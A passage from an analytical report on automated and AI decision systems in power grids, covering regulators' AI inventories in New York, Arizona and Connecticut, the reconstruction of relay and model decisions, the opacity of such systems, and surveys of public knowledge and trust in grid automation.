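| Purpose | To disconnect about 150 MW of demand when the grid is badly short of power, and so prevent a wider blackout |
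| Advisory or closed-loop | Closed-loop, with a fixed rule |
| Supplier | Name of the manufacturer, model number and software version; a contractor installed the relays in 2014 |
| Data | Frequency, which each relay measures for itself without a link to the control centre |
| Limits | Each relay opens one circuit if frequency stays below 59.5 hertz for a tenth of a second; it can't reconnect the circuit; none of the circuits supplies a hospital |
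| Person responsible | Head of protection engineering for the settings; control-room manager for reconnection |
| Fallback | Other relays disconnect further circuits at lower frequencies; operators can disconnect customers by hand if they have minutes to spare |
| Records | Each relay stores the time, the frequency and its own action; the utility keeps copies for seven years |
| Last check | In March 2026 technicians read the settings of 26 relays, and all matched the approved value; they have not yet visited the other four |

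The last row is included because a list of approved settings shows only what the company intended. If each relay controls about 5 MW, this utility has recent evidence of the settings for 130 MW of its load shedding and relies on a contractor's paperwork from 2014 for the other 20 MW. Grouping the relays keeps the inventory short, but the entry must list any that differ from the rest.

A description of a learned model also needs to include the period its training data covers, the date it was last retrained and the size of its errors on extreme days. This applies even to systems that only advise operators, because a wrong forecast can be expensive. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, told Utility Dive that a one-degree error in a temperature forecast can shift its power needs by about 100 MW. If that leaves the utility short on a very cold or very hot day, emergency power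 can cost up to $100,000 an hour.

### What regulators have asked for

The Arizona Corporation Commission opened a docket on 24 March 2026 inviting electricity, gas and larger water companies to describe their use of AI (*Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026). The request covers planning, forecasting, storm response and equipment purchases, and the commission promised a workshop before the end of the year. Mondaq's legal guide *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reported that, as of August, no other US state had opened a formal examination and no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations.

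New York's commission went further on 17 September and made reporting compulsory. The order covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). They must file reports twice a year. The first is due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, or around 16 November if the period began on the day of the vote. Each utility must provide a complete inventory of its uses of AI and disclose its policies and procedures. The commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI and use the information to decide what further regulation it needs. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the inventory.

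Until the first reports arrive, the order shows what the regulators want to know but little about what the utilities run. Its definition of AI may also leave out much of the equipment that acts without approval. Utility Dive quotes the order as defining an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This wording matches the opening of a definition in federal law, which Stewart and colleagues quote at greater length. The federal text goes on to describe systems that use automated analysis to turn what they perceive into models, then draw inferences from those models. An ordinary protection relay, which decides when to open a circuit breaker to clear a fault, would fit the order's quoted wording if read literally, but a relay with a fixed setting doesn't build models or draw inferences from them.

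A utility could therefore file an honest and complete AI inventory that omits its load shedding. That omission is reasonable for a regulator worried about what it calls hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and "functional brittleness", but the inventory would not fully show which decisions the utility makes without a person. It would also miss some changes to the models it does list, because a model that the utility retrains every month will change several times between reports.

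On 13 October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority (PURA) to open a review of utilities' use of AI. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, reports that they cited statements by the energy companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. Although the companies had said publicly that they used it, the officials complained in the petition that the extent and scope of that use are not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*. WSHU, a public radio station, also wrongly told its audience that the petition concerned the regulator's own use of AI. PURA now has to decide whether to open the review.

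The officials' announcement, published in Greenwich Free Press as *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*, asks for each system's objectives and level of human oversight, and includes outside suppliers and smart metering. Those are good questions, and press accounts of the New York order don't mention the level of oversight or the suppliers. The announcement's evidence of harm is weaker. It claims that recent Californian wildfires were ten times bigger than a utility's AI had forecast, and cites reports that conventional weather models did better than AI models on a north-eastern storm. But it concedes that nobody knows whether any utility in the region used an AI model for that storm. Both examples concern forecasts, so they are a reason to check forecasts but are very limited evidence about automatic control.

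### Where grids use machine learning

Until regulators publish what they collect, most of the evidence comes from companies' own accounts, and an announcement may refer to a working system, a contract or a research grant. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The funding shows which tools the department hopes to have, but not whether control rooms have them yet.

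The table separates uses that a company or regulator describes as current from those that are still plans, grants or proposals.

| Task | In use | Planned, funded or proposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | New York utilities predict power cuts and electricity use | Santee Cooper is building a demand forecast with Google | Utility Dive |
| Inspection | Con Edison looks for equipment problems; the New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation | | Utility Dive |
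| Planning and connections | National Grid looks for spare capacity for large new customers | Exelon's utilities are to receive software that plans the routes of new lines | Utility Dive |
| Advice to operators | GridOptions suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines; ERCOT's models give its staff recommendations | Tools to support operators in real time | Earlier sections; Larson |
| Direct control of grid equipment | None among these companies | Tools to manage grid operations | Larson |

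Stewart and colleagues and RAND both go further than the table, writing that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault means opening switches on either side of it, so a learned model that did this without approval would be controlling the grid directly. However, Stewart and colleagues cite a blog post by Plexigrid, a company that sells grid software, and RAND names no operator that uses AI this way. Utilities have also long had automatic switching schemes that isolate faults by fixed rules, and someone could easily describe one of these as AI.

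On this evidence, machine learning is well established in forecasting and inspection, and operators in at least some control rooms use it for advice. The evidence that it directly operates grid equipment is weak. New York's inventories could change that conclusion by revealing experimental controllers that companies have little reason to announce because they might be embarrassing.

Learned models may already have more freedom on the customer's side of the meter. RAND reports that AI has started in recent years to adjust heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings and to move electricity use to cheaper hours. Its researchers modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe. Adjusting heating and cooling more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Moving electricity use barely affected prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand.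 A third use, automatic control of wind turbines, saved almost nothing. These results come from a model, not from measurements on a working grid, but they suggest that software in customers' buildings can matter to a utility even if the utility wouldn't think to list it among its systems.

### Four kinds of opacity

Even when an inventory shows that a system exists, people may be unable to find out why it acted. This opacity has at least four causes, each with its own remedy.

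Secrecy is the most familiar kind of opacity, where someone at the utility presumably has the information but outsiders can't get it. Santee Cooper says it will use agentic AI, software that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, but it declined to tell Utility Dive which processes it intends to automate. In Connecticut, Eversource has tried to seal a large volume of material from a case about its prices, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Eversource's bid to seal 300,000 rate case pages draws pushback*. The chairman of PURA, the state's utility regulator, was uncomfortable relying on the company's redactions when his agency would have to defend them. Giving a regulator access to confidential records solves this problem for the regulator but not for the public.

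People who have all the documents may still lack the expertise to interpret them. The formula for area control error is public, but most customers could not use it to tell whether their grid was in balance. Utility staff may lack expertise too. Stewart and colleagues argue that using AI successfully requires understanding both how the model works and what it is doing on the grid. The suppliers they describe often have a background in one or the other, and a small utility that buys the product may have nobody who can question it. More disclosure won't help in these cases unless the utility or its regulator can hire someone independent to interpret it.

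Even an expert with full access can't read the reasoning behind some learned models' decisions, because nobody wrote the rule. Engineers can print out every number in the model, but they won't find a sentence such as "demand will rise because schools reopen on Monday". They can study how the model behaves, restrict what it may do, or choose a simpler model whose rule they can read, though it may be less accurate.

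Older equipment can be opaque simply because nobody has checked its settings. In 2019, a wrong setting disconnected Scottish customers too early. No one was hiding it, and any protection engineer who looked at it could have understood it. The remedy is to send a technician to read and test the device, but this is tedious and costs money, so it is easy to postpone.

One system can be opaque in several of these ways. A small utility might buy a fault detector whose supplier keeps the model secret, have no staff who can assess its output, and leave the alarm threshold at the factory default. Publishing the model would fix only the first of these problems. Anyone who complains that a system is opaque should therefore say who lacks what information, because a general demand for transparency may produce a large file that doesn't contain it.

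### Whether a utility can reconstruct a decision

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. The claim is alarming if true, but it is one person's judgement about a whole industry, and the article's summary includes no survey or count to support it.

The three parts of the claim are not equally difficult. The record for one of the relays in the sample entry shows that frequency fell to 59.48 hertz and stayed there for a tenth of a second, and that the relay then opened its circuit. It did so because the frequency was below its approved setting of 59.5 hertz. An engineer can check all this in a few minutes, and can then ask the head of protection engineering why that setting was chosen.

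Suppose a machine-learning model forecast demand of 2,700 MW for a cold evening and actual demand was 2,900 MW. The utility needs a copy of the weather forecast and other inputs as they stood when the model used them, since later corrections may have overwritten the originals. To confirm that the model produced its forecast from those inputs, an engineer has to run the same version on them and get 2,700 MW again. This is impossible if the utility has retrained the model and kept no copy of the old version.

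The engineer can look for the cause by changing one input at a time. If lowering the temperature by two degrees raises the forecast by 180 MW, and changing the weekday hardly affects it, an error in the temperature is a more likely cause than the calendar. This test gives evidence of how the model behaves, and another engineer can repeat it. It can still mislead, because inputs such as cold and darkness usually change together, and the model may respond oddly to combinations that were absent from its training data.

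The decisions of agentic systems are harder still to reconstruct. These systems may consult documents, run other programs and revise a plan before acting. Many also give different answers to the same request on different occasions, so running one again may not reproduce what it did, and it has to record each step as it happens. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, says that accountability requires, among other things, logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, a record of which version of each policy applied, records of the tools the system used, a way for people to override it, and clear boundaries of responsibility. The survey also distinguishes a justification composed afterwards from an explanation that somebody can test. The difference matters with language models, which readily produce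 a fluent explanation when asked, though the system may have acted for some other reason.

The expert's claim is probably closer to the truth for purchased tools at small utilities than for the control rooms of large ones. Utilities that buy AI inside other products may never receive the inputs or the old versions. But NERC's security standards already require strict control of access and changes to any system that can reach the important computers of the high-voltage grid. Companies may find this difficult when they update a model frequently, according to Mondaq, but a utility that complies should at least know which version was running.

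This standard should apply to fixed-rule systems as well as AI. Ofgem could not fully trace the shutdowns of some small British generators in 2019, even though their relays followed fixed rules.

A regulator could measure the share of decisions a utility can reconstruct, rather than rely on the expert's impression. It would choose past decisions at random, give the utility a week to reconstruct each one, and count the successes. The sample has to be large enough to reveal failures. A utility that can't reconstruct a quarter of its decisions would still get a perfect score on a sample of ten about 6% of the time (0.75^10). With a sample of thirty, even a utility that fails on only one decision in ten would get a perfect score about 4% of the time. The sample should include recommendations that staff rejected, because these show whether anyone was really reviewing the advice.

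### When some operators have AI and others do not

All of this treats one system at a time, but RAND simulations suggest that the combination of systems on a grid can cause its own problems. RAND simulated a working power grid thousands of times, increasing the number of grid operators that had AI. The grid performed well at first, but its performance began to decline once a "critical mass" of operators had AI.

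RAND attributes this to operators with AI choosing from a much wider range of actions. The others struggled to make sense of unexpected moves and to respond as the grid's performance began to fluctuate. This is plausible because people who run neighbouring parts of a grid rely on each other to behave predictably, and an action that helps one area can look like a fault to operators in the next.

The result comes from a working paper, and RAND's public summary omits most of what a reader would need to judge how serious the effect is. It doesn't define performance or report the size of the decline, the share of operators with AI at which it began, or whether performance recovers once every operator has AI. If performance does recover, the danger lies in the transition, and operators might avoid it by adopting AI together or by agreeing on which moves to announce. Otherwise, the AI itself is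 the problem and coordinating its adoption won't be enough. Real operators can also telephone each other and agree on new procedures, which a simulation may not capture. The finding is a good reason to investigate grids where only some operators have AI, but a regulator can't use it to set a limit on the number of operators with AI.

RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system, and that they set up "sandboxes" where companies can test it before deployment. Such a test could be falsely reassuring. If a company tested its AI on a simulated grid where nobody else used any, the grid might perform well, as the one in RAND's simulation did before AI use reached a critical mass. A realistic test would have to include the systems that neighbouring operators run, which is possible only if those operators have drawn up inventories and are willing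 to share them.

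## Measuring what the public knows, and finding why knowledge comes late

Even with a complete inventory of automated systems, a regulator would need to survey people to find out whether any customers have heard of them. The survey would need to ask what these systems decide, how they can fail and who is responsible for them. Asking only whether people understand the electricity grid would reveal little about any of this.

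### How to measure understanding

Researchers can ask people to answer factual questions, describe a system in their own words, or rate their own knowledge. These methods go wrong in different ways, so a good survey uses more than one.

Factual questions are quick to score and easy to compare between places and years, but people can guess. Suppose a question has four possible answers and 40% of people choose the right one. If k is the share who really know, and everyone else guesses at random, then

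k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 40%

which gives k = 20%, so half the correct answers were luck. Offering "don't know" reduces guessing, though cautious people may choose it even when they have a good idea of the answer. The wording can also give the answer away. Anyone who reads "Which equipment disconnects homes automatically when the grid is short of power?" has just learned that some equipment does.

Asking people to describe a technology in their own words can reveal mistakes that no researcher would have thought to list. *Understanding and beliefs about smart energy technology* (Raimi and Carrico, 2016) reports a March 2014 online survey that asked 305 Americans to define a smart meter (a digital electricity meter that the utility can read remotely) and the smart grid (a grid with two-way digital communication about supply and demand). Among those who saw the smart-meter questions first, 64% showed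 no understanding of the term. Almost a quarter thought it was an intelligence test, and another 12% described a parking meter.

But a good description doesn't always show knowledge. About half the definitions of the smart grid were at least somewhat accurate, although only 32% of the full sample said they had heard the term. Some people probably worked out a sensible meaning from the two words. Scoring descriptions is also slow, and markers may disagree or give credit for fluent writing.

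Self-ratings are the cheapest way to measure knowledge, but the results depend heavily on wording. Ipsos' *Three in four concerned their gas/electric utility bill will increase this year* (2026), a poll of American adults, found that 65% of bill payers said they were familiar with how their bills are determined, but only 38% agreed that they fully understood what drives the costs. Ipsos also asked people to name the body that regulates their utility. Checking the answers of the 42% who said they were familiar with the regulator would show how many overrated their knowledge.

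Measured awareness also depends on the answer options. DESNZ (2026), the UK's energy department, reported that 75% of people were aware of the need for more electricity network infrastructure. This included anyone who chose "hardly anything but I've heard of this", and only 22% said they knew a fair amount or a lot. The department had removed the "don't know" option in 2024, but it reappeared by mistake in summer 2025 and 4% of people chose it. The department excluded them to keep its figures comparable, which put awareness at 81% instead of about 78%.

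People may also answer an easier question than the one the researcher meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. Similarly, a person who can read a meter and reset a tripped switch may say they understand how their electricity supply works, meaning they know how to use it.

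### The illusion of explanatory depth

Even with clear wording, people tend to overrate how well they understand devices. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People's confidence drops once they try to explain how a device works.

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of who is most prone to the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell after people wrote their explanations. Someone who gives a zip a 5, gets stuck explaining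 how the slider joins the teeth, and then gives it a 3 had overestimated their understanding by two points.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta less than their knowledge of how things work. It is therefore unlikely that just taking a test makes people more modest. People notice at once when they can't name a capital, but they may picture a zip without noticing that the picture leaves out how it works.

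Other researchers have found the illusion in children and in experts. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied it in children from kindergarten to fourth grade. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. In these studies, power increased people's general overconfidence but had only a small effect on this illusion. A utility's directors may therefore be no better than its customers at judging how well they understand load shedding, and asking them to explain it would be a simple way to check.

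Ratings can also drop because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that it accounts for part of a related finding, the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which most non-experts overestimate their skills. If a researcher looked only at people who began very confident, their ratings would probably fall a little even if they explained nothing. A comparison group that rates itself twice without writing an explanation would show how much of the drop comes from regression to the mean.

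None of this research shows how large the illusion is for automatic grid control. It is probably larger for familiar equipment, such as switches and power lines, than for relays people have never heard of. People who have never heard of load shedding have no false confidence to lose, so they need to be told it exists. Those who wrongly think they understand it may learn more from trying to explain it.

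### Five questions about automatic grid control

The questions below are for customers in Britain, and a researcher elsewhere would have to adjust the answers. The order of the questions matters because the later ones reveal part of the answer to the second.

| Question | Good answer | What other answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How well could you explain what happens on the grid, step by step, when a large power station suddenly stops? (1 = not at all, 7 = completely) | None; ask again after question 2 | A lower second rating suggests overconfidence; two low ratings suggest that the person knows the limits of their knowledge |
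| 2. Please explain what happens in the first ten seconds, and who or what does it. | Automatic equipment makes other power stations and batteries supply more power before anyone gives an order | "Engineers start another power station" shows a belief that people have time to decide; "AI takes over" confuses automation with artificial intelligence |
| 3. If the grid becomes dangerously short of power within seconds, who or what disconnects the first customers? (Control-room staff; automatic equipment; energy suppliers; the government; don't know) | Automatic equipment | "Control-room staff" shows a belief in human review; "energy suppliers" confuses the companies that sell electricity with those that run the network |
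| 4. Your street loses power for half an hour and the next street doesn't. Does this tell you whether the automatic equipment worked properly? Why? | No, because the equipment may have disconnected your street deliberately to save the rest of the grid | "Yes, it failed" treats every power cut as a fault; "no" without a reason may be a guess |
| 5. Who decided beforehand which streets would lose power first? | The company that runs the local network, even if the person can't name it | "A computer" shows awareness of the automation but not of the people who set it up; "nobody" shows that the person sees no one to hold responsible |

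Someone who answers only the last three well knows enough to ask a utility useful questions. An amateur engineer might answer the second and third well but fail the fifth, and so not know whom to hold responsible.

A researcher could also ask whether people have heard of an invented device, such as a "Harlow balancing valve". If 30% say they have heard of load shedding and 12% say the same of the valve, some of the 30% have probably never heard of load shedding.

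### What surveys have found

No representative survey appears to have asked the public directly about automatic grid control. The closest research covers the companies that run the grid, people's bills, new power lines, and AI in energy.

*Visible technologies, invisible organisations* (Devine-Wright, Devine-Wright and Sherry-Brennan, 2010) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,041 UK adults about how electricity reaches their homes. People thought mainly of things they could see, such as cables and wires, and seldom of a network. The companies that operate the grid were largely invisible to them. Someone who pictures the electricity supply this way has little reason to wonder what controls it.

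In February 2026, Ofgem (2026) held workshops with 61 people from a wide range of backgrounds. Most had never heard of the companies that run their local networks, so they had no basis for judging whether those companies did their work well or spent money wisely. "I didn't even know they exist," one said. Some still confused these companies with energy suppliers after two workshops. The panel was too small to give a reliable national percentage, but its members had time to explain what they did and didn't know, which a poll rarely allows.

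American customers say they know rather more, perhaps because they were asked about companies that bill them. In the Ipsos poll, 72% said they were familiar with their local utility. Only 11% said they were very familiar with the agency that regulates it, and 30% didn't know whether the company serving their home was private, public or a cooperative. These answers concern who is responsible for the grid and don't show whether people know that relays can disconnect their street.

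The best evidence on whether people know that AI works in the background comes from three workshops with just 36 energy consumers, held in June 2024. Ofgem's *Understanding consumer attitudes on AI use in the energy sector* (2024) reports that most participants believed energy companies already used AI widely, for example to share information about bills and tariffs and to help manage datasets. They may therefore have been right that AI was in use without picturing software that helps run a network.

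General polls about AI can't fill this gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* presents a 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which more than half said they had a good understanding of what AI is. These self-ratings may be inaccurate, and even accurate ones would show little about what people know of grid control, most of which uses no AI.

Adding question 3 to an existing survey would give a first estimate at little cost. Suitable British surveys include DESNZ's regular survey and the Ofgem survey reported in *Flexibility and Net Zero Survey Findings Report 2025* (2025), which covers households that change when they use electricity.

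### Why knowledge comes late

A single survey can show that the public knows little, but to measure a lag, researchers would have to ask the same questions before a system enters service and for years afterwards. The closest evidence comes from two studies about sixteen years apart, by Devine-Wright and colleagues and by Ofgem, which both found that network companies were almost unknown. Their methods differed, but the similar results suggest that the public may not be catching up at all. Secrecy and slow investigations may be partly responsible, and other explanations concern how people learn.

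The sociologist Susan Leigh Star argued in 1999 that people notice infrastructure mainly when it breaks. If so, they should learn about the grid during and after power cuts. A few members of Ofgem's panel had come across their network company while searching online during a power cut. Another panellist, who was on a register of customers who receive extra help, had been called by the company during a power cut but hadn't realised who was calling. So people can notice a power cut without learning who runs the network, let alone which device disconnected them.

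Load shedding is a better test, because it disconnects some streets and spares others for reasons that have little to do with what residents know. After the British power cut of 2019, a researcher could have put question 3 to some of the 1.15 million disconnected customers and to neighbours who kept their power. With a thousand people in each group, a difference of more than about four percentage points would have been unlikely to arise by chance. If the disconnected customers had done no better, that would have been strong evidence that a breakdown alone teaches people little about automatic control.

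Another explanation is that customers don't choose the system and can't leave it, so they have no reason to compare it with anything else. Chilvers and Pallett, in *Energy Democracies and Publics in the Making*, write that the centralised energy systems of the twentieth century seemed to leave people little role except as "passive consumers". *Making electricity networks "visible"*, based on interviews with British network companies and Ofgem, found that regulatory changes had encouraged companies to involve outsiders more, but pointed to their regional monopolies as a complication. British households can choose who sells them electricity but not who runs their local wires, and Ofgem's panel knew much more about suppliers than about network companies.

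However, suppliers also advertise and send bills. Most Americans in the Ipsos poll said they were familiar with their utility, even though 39% of bill payers named lack of choice as a main frustration. Regular contact may matter more than choice. A network company could test this by adding a short explanation of load shedding to the bills of a random half of its customers. If those customers learned about load shedding without gaining any new choice, lack of choice could not be the main obstacle to learning.

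A third possibility is that people miss changes that arrive through software and settings, with no launch or visible equipment. Raimi and Carrico's results give this some support. In states where smart meters were common, 41% of respondents were aware of them in their community, compared with 17% where they were rare. For the smart grid as a whole, which is harder to see, the figures were 16% and 6%. But even where meters were common, most respondents were unaware of them after reading a description, so people can miss visible equipment too. The lack of a launch also doesn't explain why people remain unaware of relays that have been in use for decades. A direct test would be to announce a software change in one region and make the same change unannounced in another. If people in both regions knew equally little a year later, the lack of a launch would not be the reason.

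The best-supported explanation is that learning takes effort and gives an individual little power. Suppose a better load-shedding plan would be worth £50 to each of a million customers. One customer could learn enough to comment on the plan by giving up an evening she values at £30, and her comment would have a one in 10,000 chance of changing it. Her own expected gain is £50 ÷ 10,000, or half a penny, so she has good reason not to bother. Economists call this decision rational ignorance. The expected gain to all customers combined is £5,000, far more than the £30 she would give up.

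Several findings fit this account. In the Ipsos poll, 80% of people felt powerless to control what they pay for gas and electricity, though the question was about charges, not how the grid works. Some members of Ofgem's panel knew about their network company because they had installed a car charger or solar panels, which gave them a practical reason to deal with the company even though they hadn't suffered a breakdown. The rest of the panel learned a good deal once Ofgem gave them teaching material and a chance to advise the regulator. DESNZ found that 32% of people with degrees claimed to know about the need for new network infrastructure, compared with 13% of those with no qualifications. That could be because learning takes graduates less effort, or because they are more confident in rating themselves.

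A researcher could test this explanation by giving randomly chosen customers a real vote on the order in which streets lose power, then offering them and a comparison group without a vote the same optional reading. If the people with a vote read no more than the others, lack of influence would not be what was stopping them. People also learn a great deal about sport, perhaps out of curiosity, without being able to affect the results, so the explanation can't account for everything they choose to learn.

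### How much the public needs to know

One reply is that people don't need to understand mechanisms if competent institutions do. Keil (2010) gives this some support in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, concluding that ordinary people's explanations of how the world works are coarse and full of gaps, but suggesting that scientists' may not be so different. Science succeeds partly because scientists can draw on what others understand. A protection engineer also relies on colleagues who understand turbines or weather forecasts. No citizen could master the grid, the water supply and the telephone network, and requiring it would set a standard that engineers don't meet either.

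The reply is right about mechanisms, but it depends on the institutions being competent, and someone has to be able to notice when they aren't. Britain's system operator, for example, had relied heavily on the Hornsea wind farm to certify its own compliance with the rules. Some decisions also aren't purely technical. Engineers can calculate how much demand to disconnect, but not whether a poor district should lose power before a rich one.

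Institutions should not expect that informing people will make them agree. Raimi and Carrico found that people who knew more about the smart grid were more optimistic about its effects on security and affordability, but those who knew more about smart meters were more likely to think the meters harmed health. A utility that explains its systems only to win approval may stop explaining them when customers object, even though some of the objections may be valid.

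Citizens need to know only a few things: that relays may cut off their street, that people chose the settings, where to complain, and that a power cut doesn't by itself show that the equipment failed. Someone who relies on electric medical equipment at home also needs to know that load shedding can come without warning, and how to register for extra help.

Ofgem's *Understanding AI in the energy sector*, a blog post written with the Energy Ombudsman, is a useful partial model for explaining these systems to the public. It sets out benefits, risks and consumers' rights instead of teaching how the technology works. A similar explanation of load shedding would have to cover ordinary relays as well as AI.

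Not everyone has to know even this much. If 1% of the customers disconnected in 2019 had known what to ask and whom, there would have been about 11,500 informed customers. Consumer advocates, journalists and councillors can learn more on other people's behalf, so that one person's evening of reading helps many households. But it matters where the informed people live. If most of them are graduates in a few prosperous districts, a utility will hear complaints when those districts lose power first, but may hear very few when the same poor district always does.

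## Measuring trust and judging whether it is warranted

A customer may know that relays can cut off power to her street and that her network company chose their settings, but she can't check the relays herself. She has to decide whether to trust the people who can. Surveys can measure customers' trust, but to judge whether it is warranted, someone has to examine the equipment and the organisations behind it, using error rates, test results and outage records.

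### What people go by when they can't check

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed a widely used model in which people decide how far to trust someone they can't monitor by judging that party's ability, integrity and benevolence. For load shedding, ability means setting and maintaining the relays correctly. Integrity means keeping to announced rules, such as the order in which districts lose power. Benevolence means caring what happens to customers even when nobody is watching. A network company with excellent engineers may still lack benevolence, for example if it always disconnects the same poor district first because residents there rarely complain.

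Machines have no integrity or goodwill, so in *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automatic equipment, John Lee and Katrina See changed the list of qualities on which people base trust. They proposed that people judge automation by how well it performs, how it works and what its designers built it for. They described good trust as calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. Good trust also has good resolution, so that a large change in the system's ability produces a large change in trust, and it is specific, applying to a particular part or task rather than to everything the company owns.

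Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do. Copenhagen's metro has run without drivers since it opened in 2002, and passengers ride it even though they could take a bus or a bicycle. This suggests that ordinary good service can make full automation acceptable, but a passenger may dislike the idea and ride anyway to get to work on time, or may never think about it. Grid customers have even less choice, so their reliance shows almost nothing about their trust.

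The psychologists Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist used "trust" for relying on people who seem to share one's values, and "confidence" for expecting, from experience or evidence, that things will go as usual. A willingness to depend on the grid can come from either. Most customers probably have confidence because their power supply has been reliable, and haven't thought about the company's values. If the company announces a new automatic controller, past experience no longer clearly applies, and customers have more reason to ask whether the company shares their values. Earle and Siegrist's experiments suggested that people interpret a company's performance in light of its apparent values, so a good record may do little to reassure customers who think the company is greedy.

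People also rely on institutional cues, such as a licence, a safety certificate or a regulator that fines companies. These cues can't help people who don't know the institution exists, and few Americans in the Ipsos poll were very familiar with their utility's regulator. The cues can also be wrong, as with the Hornsea wind farm's certificate.

Risk researchers use the term social trust, which *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines as willingness to rely on those responsible for managing a technology or another matter of public health and safety. In *Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000), 91 people rated the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their own knowledge, and their trust in the authorities. Trust correlated strongly with judgements of risk and benefit for hazards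 that people knew little about, but not significantly for hazards they knew well.

If this holds for load shedding, which few people have heard of, then opinions about its danger will mostly reflect opinions about the company. But the study had only 91 people, and in a sample that small a correlation weaker than about 0.2 is usually not statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. A correlation also doesn't show whether the distrust or the fear came first. Some people may distrust a technology's managers because they fear the technology.

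Later researchers disagreed about how much of perceived risk trust explains. In *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (2001), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that it explains only a modest part, because people also worry about effects that experts don't know about. That worry is reasonable for a grid, where honest and capable engineers may not foresee how thousands of devices will interact. *Exposure to Risk and Trust in Information* argues that reactions to a hazard partly depend on its real severity. In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2019), a review of this research, Siegrist acknowledges that many have questioned the importance of trust, but considers it just as relevant to ask which form of trust people are using.

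### Whether trust is lost faster than it is gained

Many people in the industry assume that trust takes years to build and a day to destroy. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave this idea its best-known academic form in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. He attributes conflicts over risk to an open political system rather than to public ignorance, and argues that social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust amplify these conflicts. In his main test, students rated how much each of 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear power station would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it.

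However, a serious accident is a bigger event than a year of proper record-keeping, so it might change opinions more even if people weighed good and bad news evenly. The participants also predicted their reactions, which may differ from how their trust would change over several years.

Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food for *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004). Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but people who already had a clear view, whether for or against, mostly interpreted the news to fit it. The difference was clearest among people in the middle. This suggests that a utility customers already like may survive a failure that would ruin the reputation of one they dislike.

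Losing trust quickly after a failure can be the correct response. Suppose a customer thinks her grid is either sound, with a major failure in 1% of years, or unsound, with a major failure in 10% of years. Each year without a major failure multiplies the odds that the grid is sound by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, while a year with one multiplies them by 0.01 ÷ 0.10, or 0.1. It would take about 24 good years to make up for one failure, even though she weighs the evidence without bias.

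The size of this effect depends on how rare the failures are. If a good company answers 90% of calls promptly and a bad one answers 60%, three or four prompt answers make up for one slow one. A utility may therefore regain trust in its telephone service within months. Blackouts are rarer, so trust in its protection against them may take decades to recover if customers can judge only by its record. Evidence that the utility has found and repaired the cause of a blackout could shorten this considerably.

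### What recent polls measured

Three recent surveys cover closely related subjects but not automated decision systems on the grid: The Center Square's *More than a third of American voters don't trust U.S. power grid* (2026), the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Result |
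|---|---|---|---|
| The Center Square | 2,659 registered US voters, 2–5 March 2026 | Whether they trust the American power grid | 55% trust it (42% somewhat, 13% completely); 37% don't, including 13% who completely distrust it |
| OECD | People in OECD countries, 2025; each country counts equally in the average | "How confident are you" that government agencies using AI in future will achieve six outcomes, from 0 to 10 | 35% were confident of none of the six (a score of 6 or more counts as confident); 22% were confident of five or six |
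| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% do, "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 |

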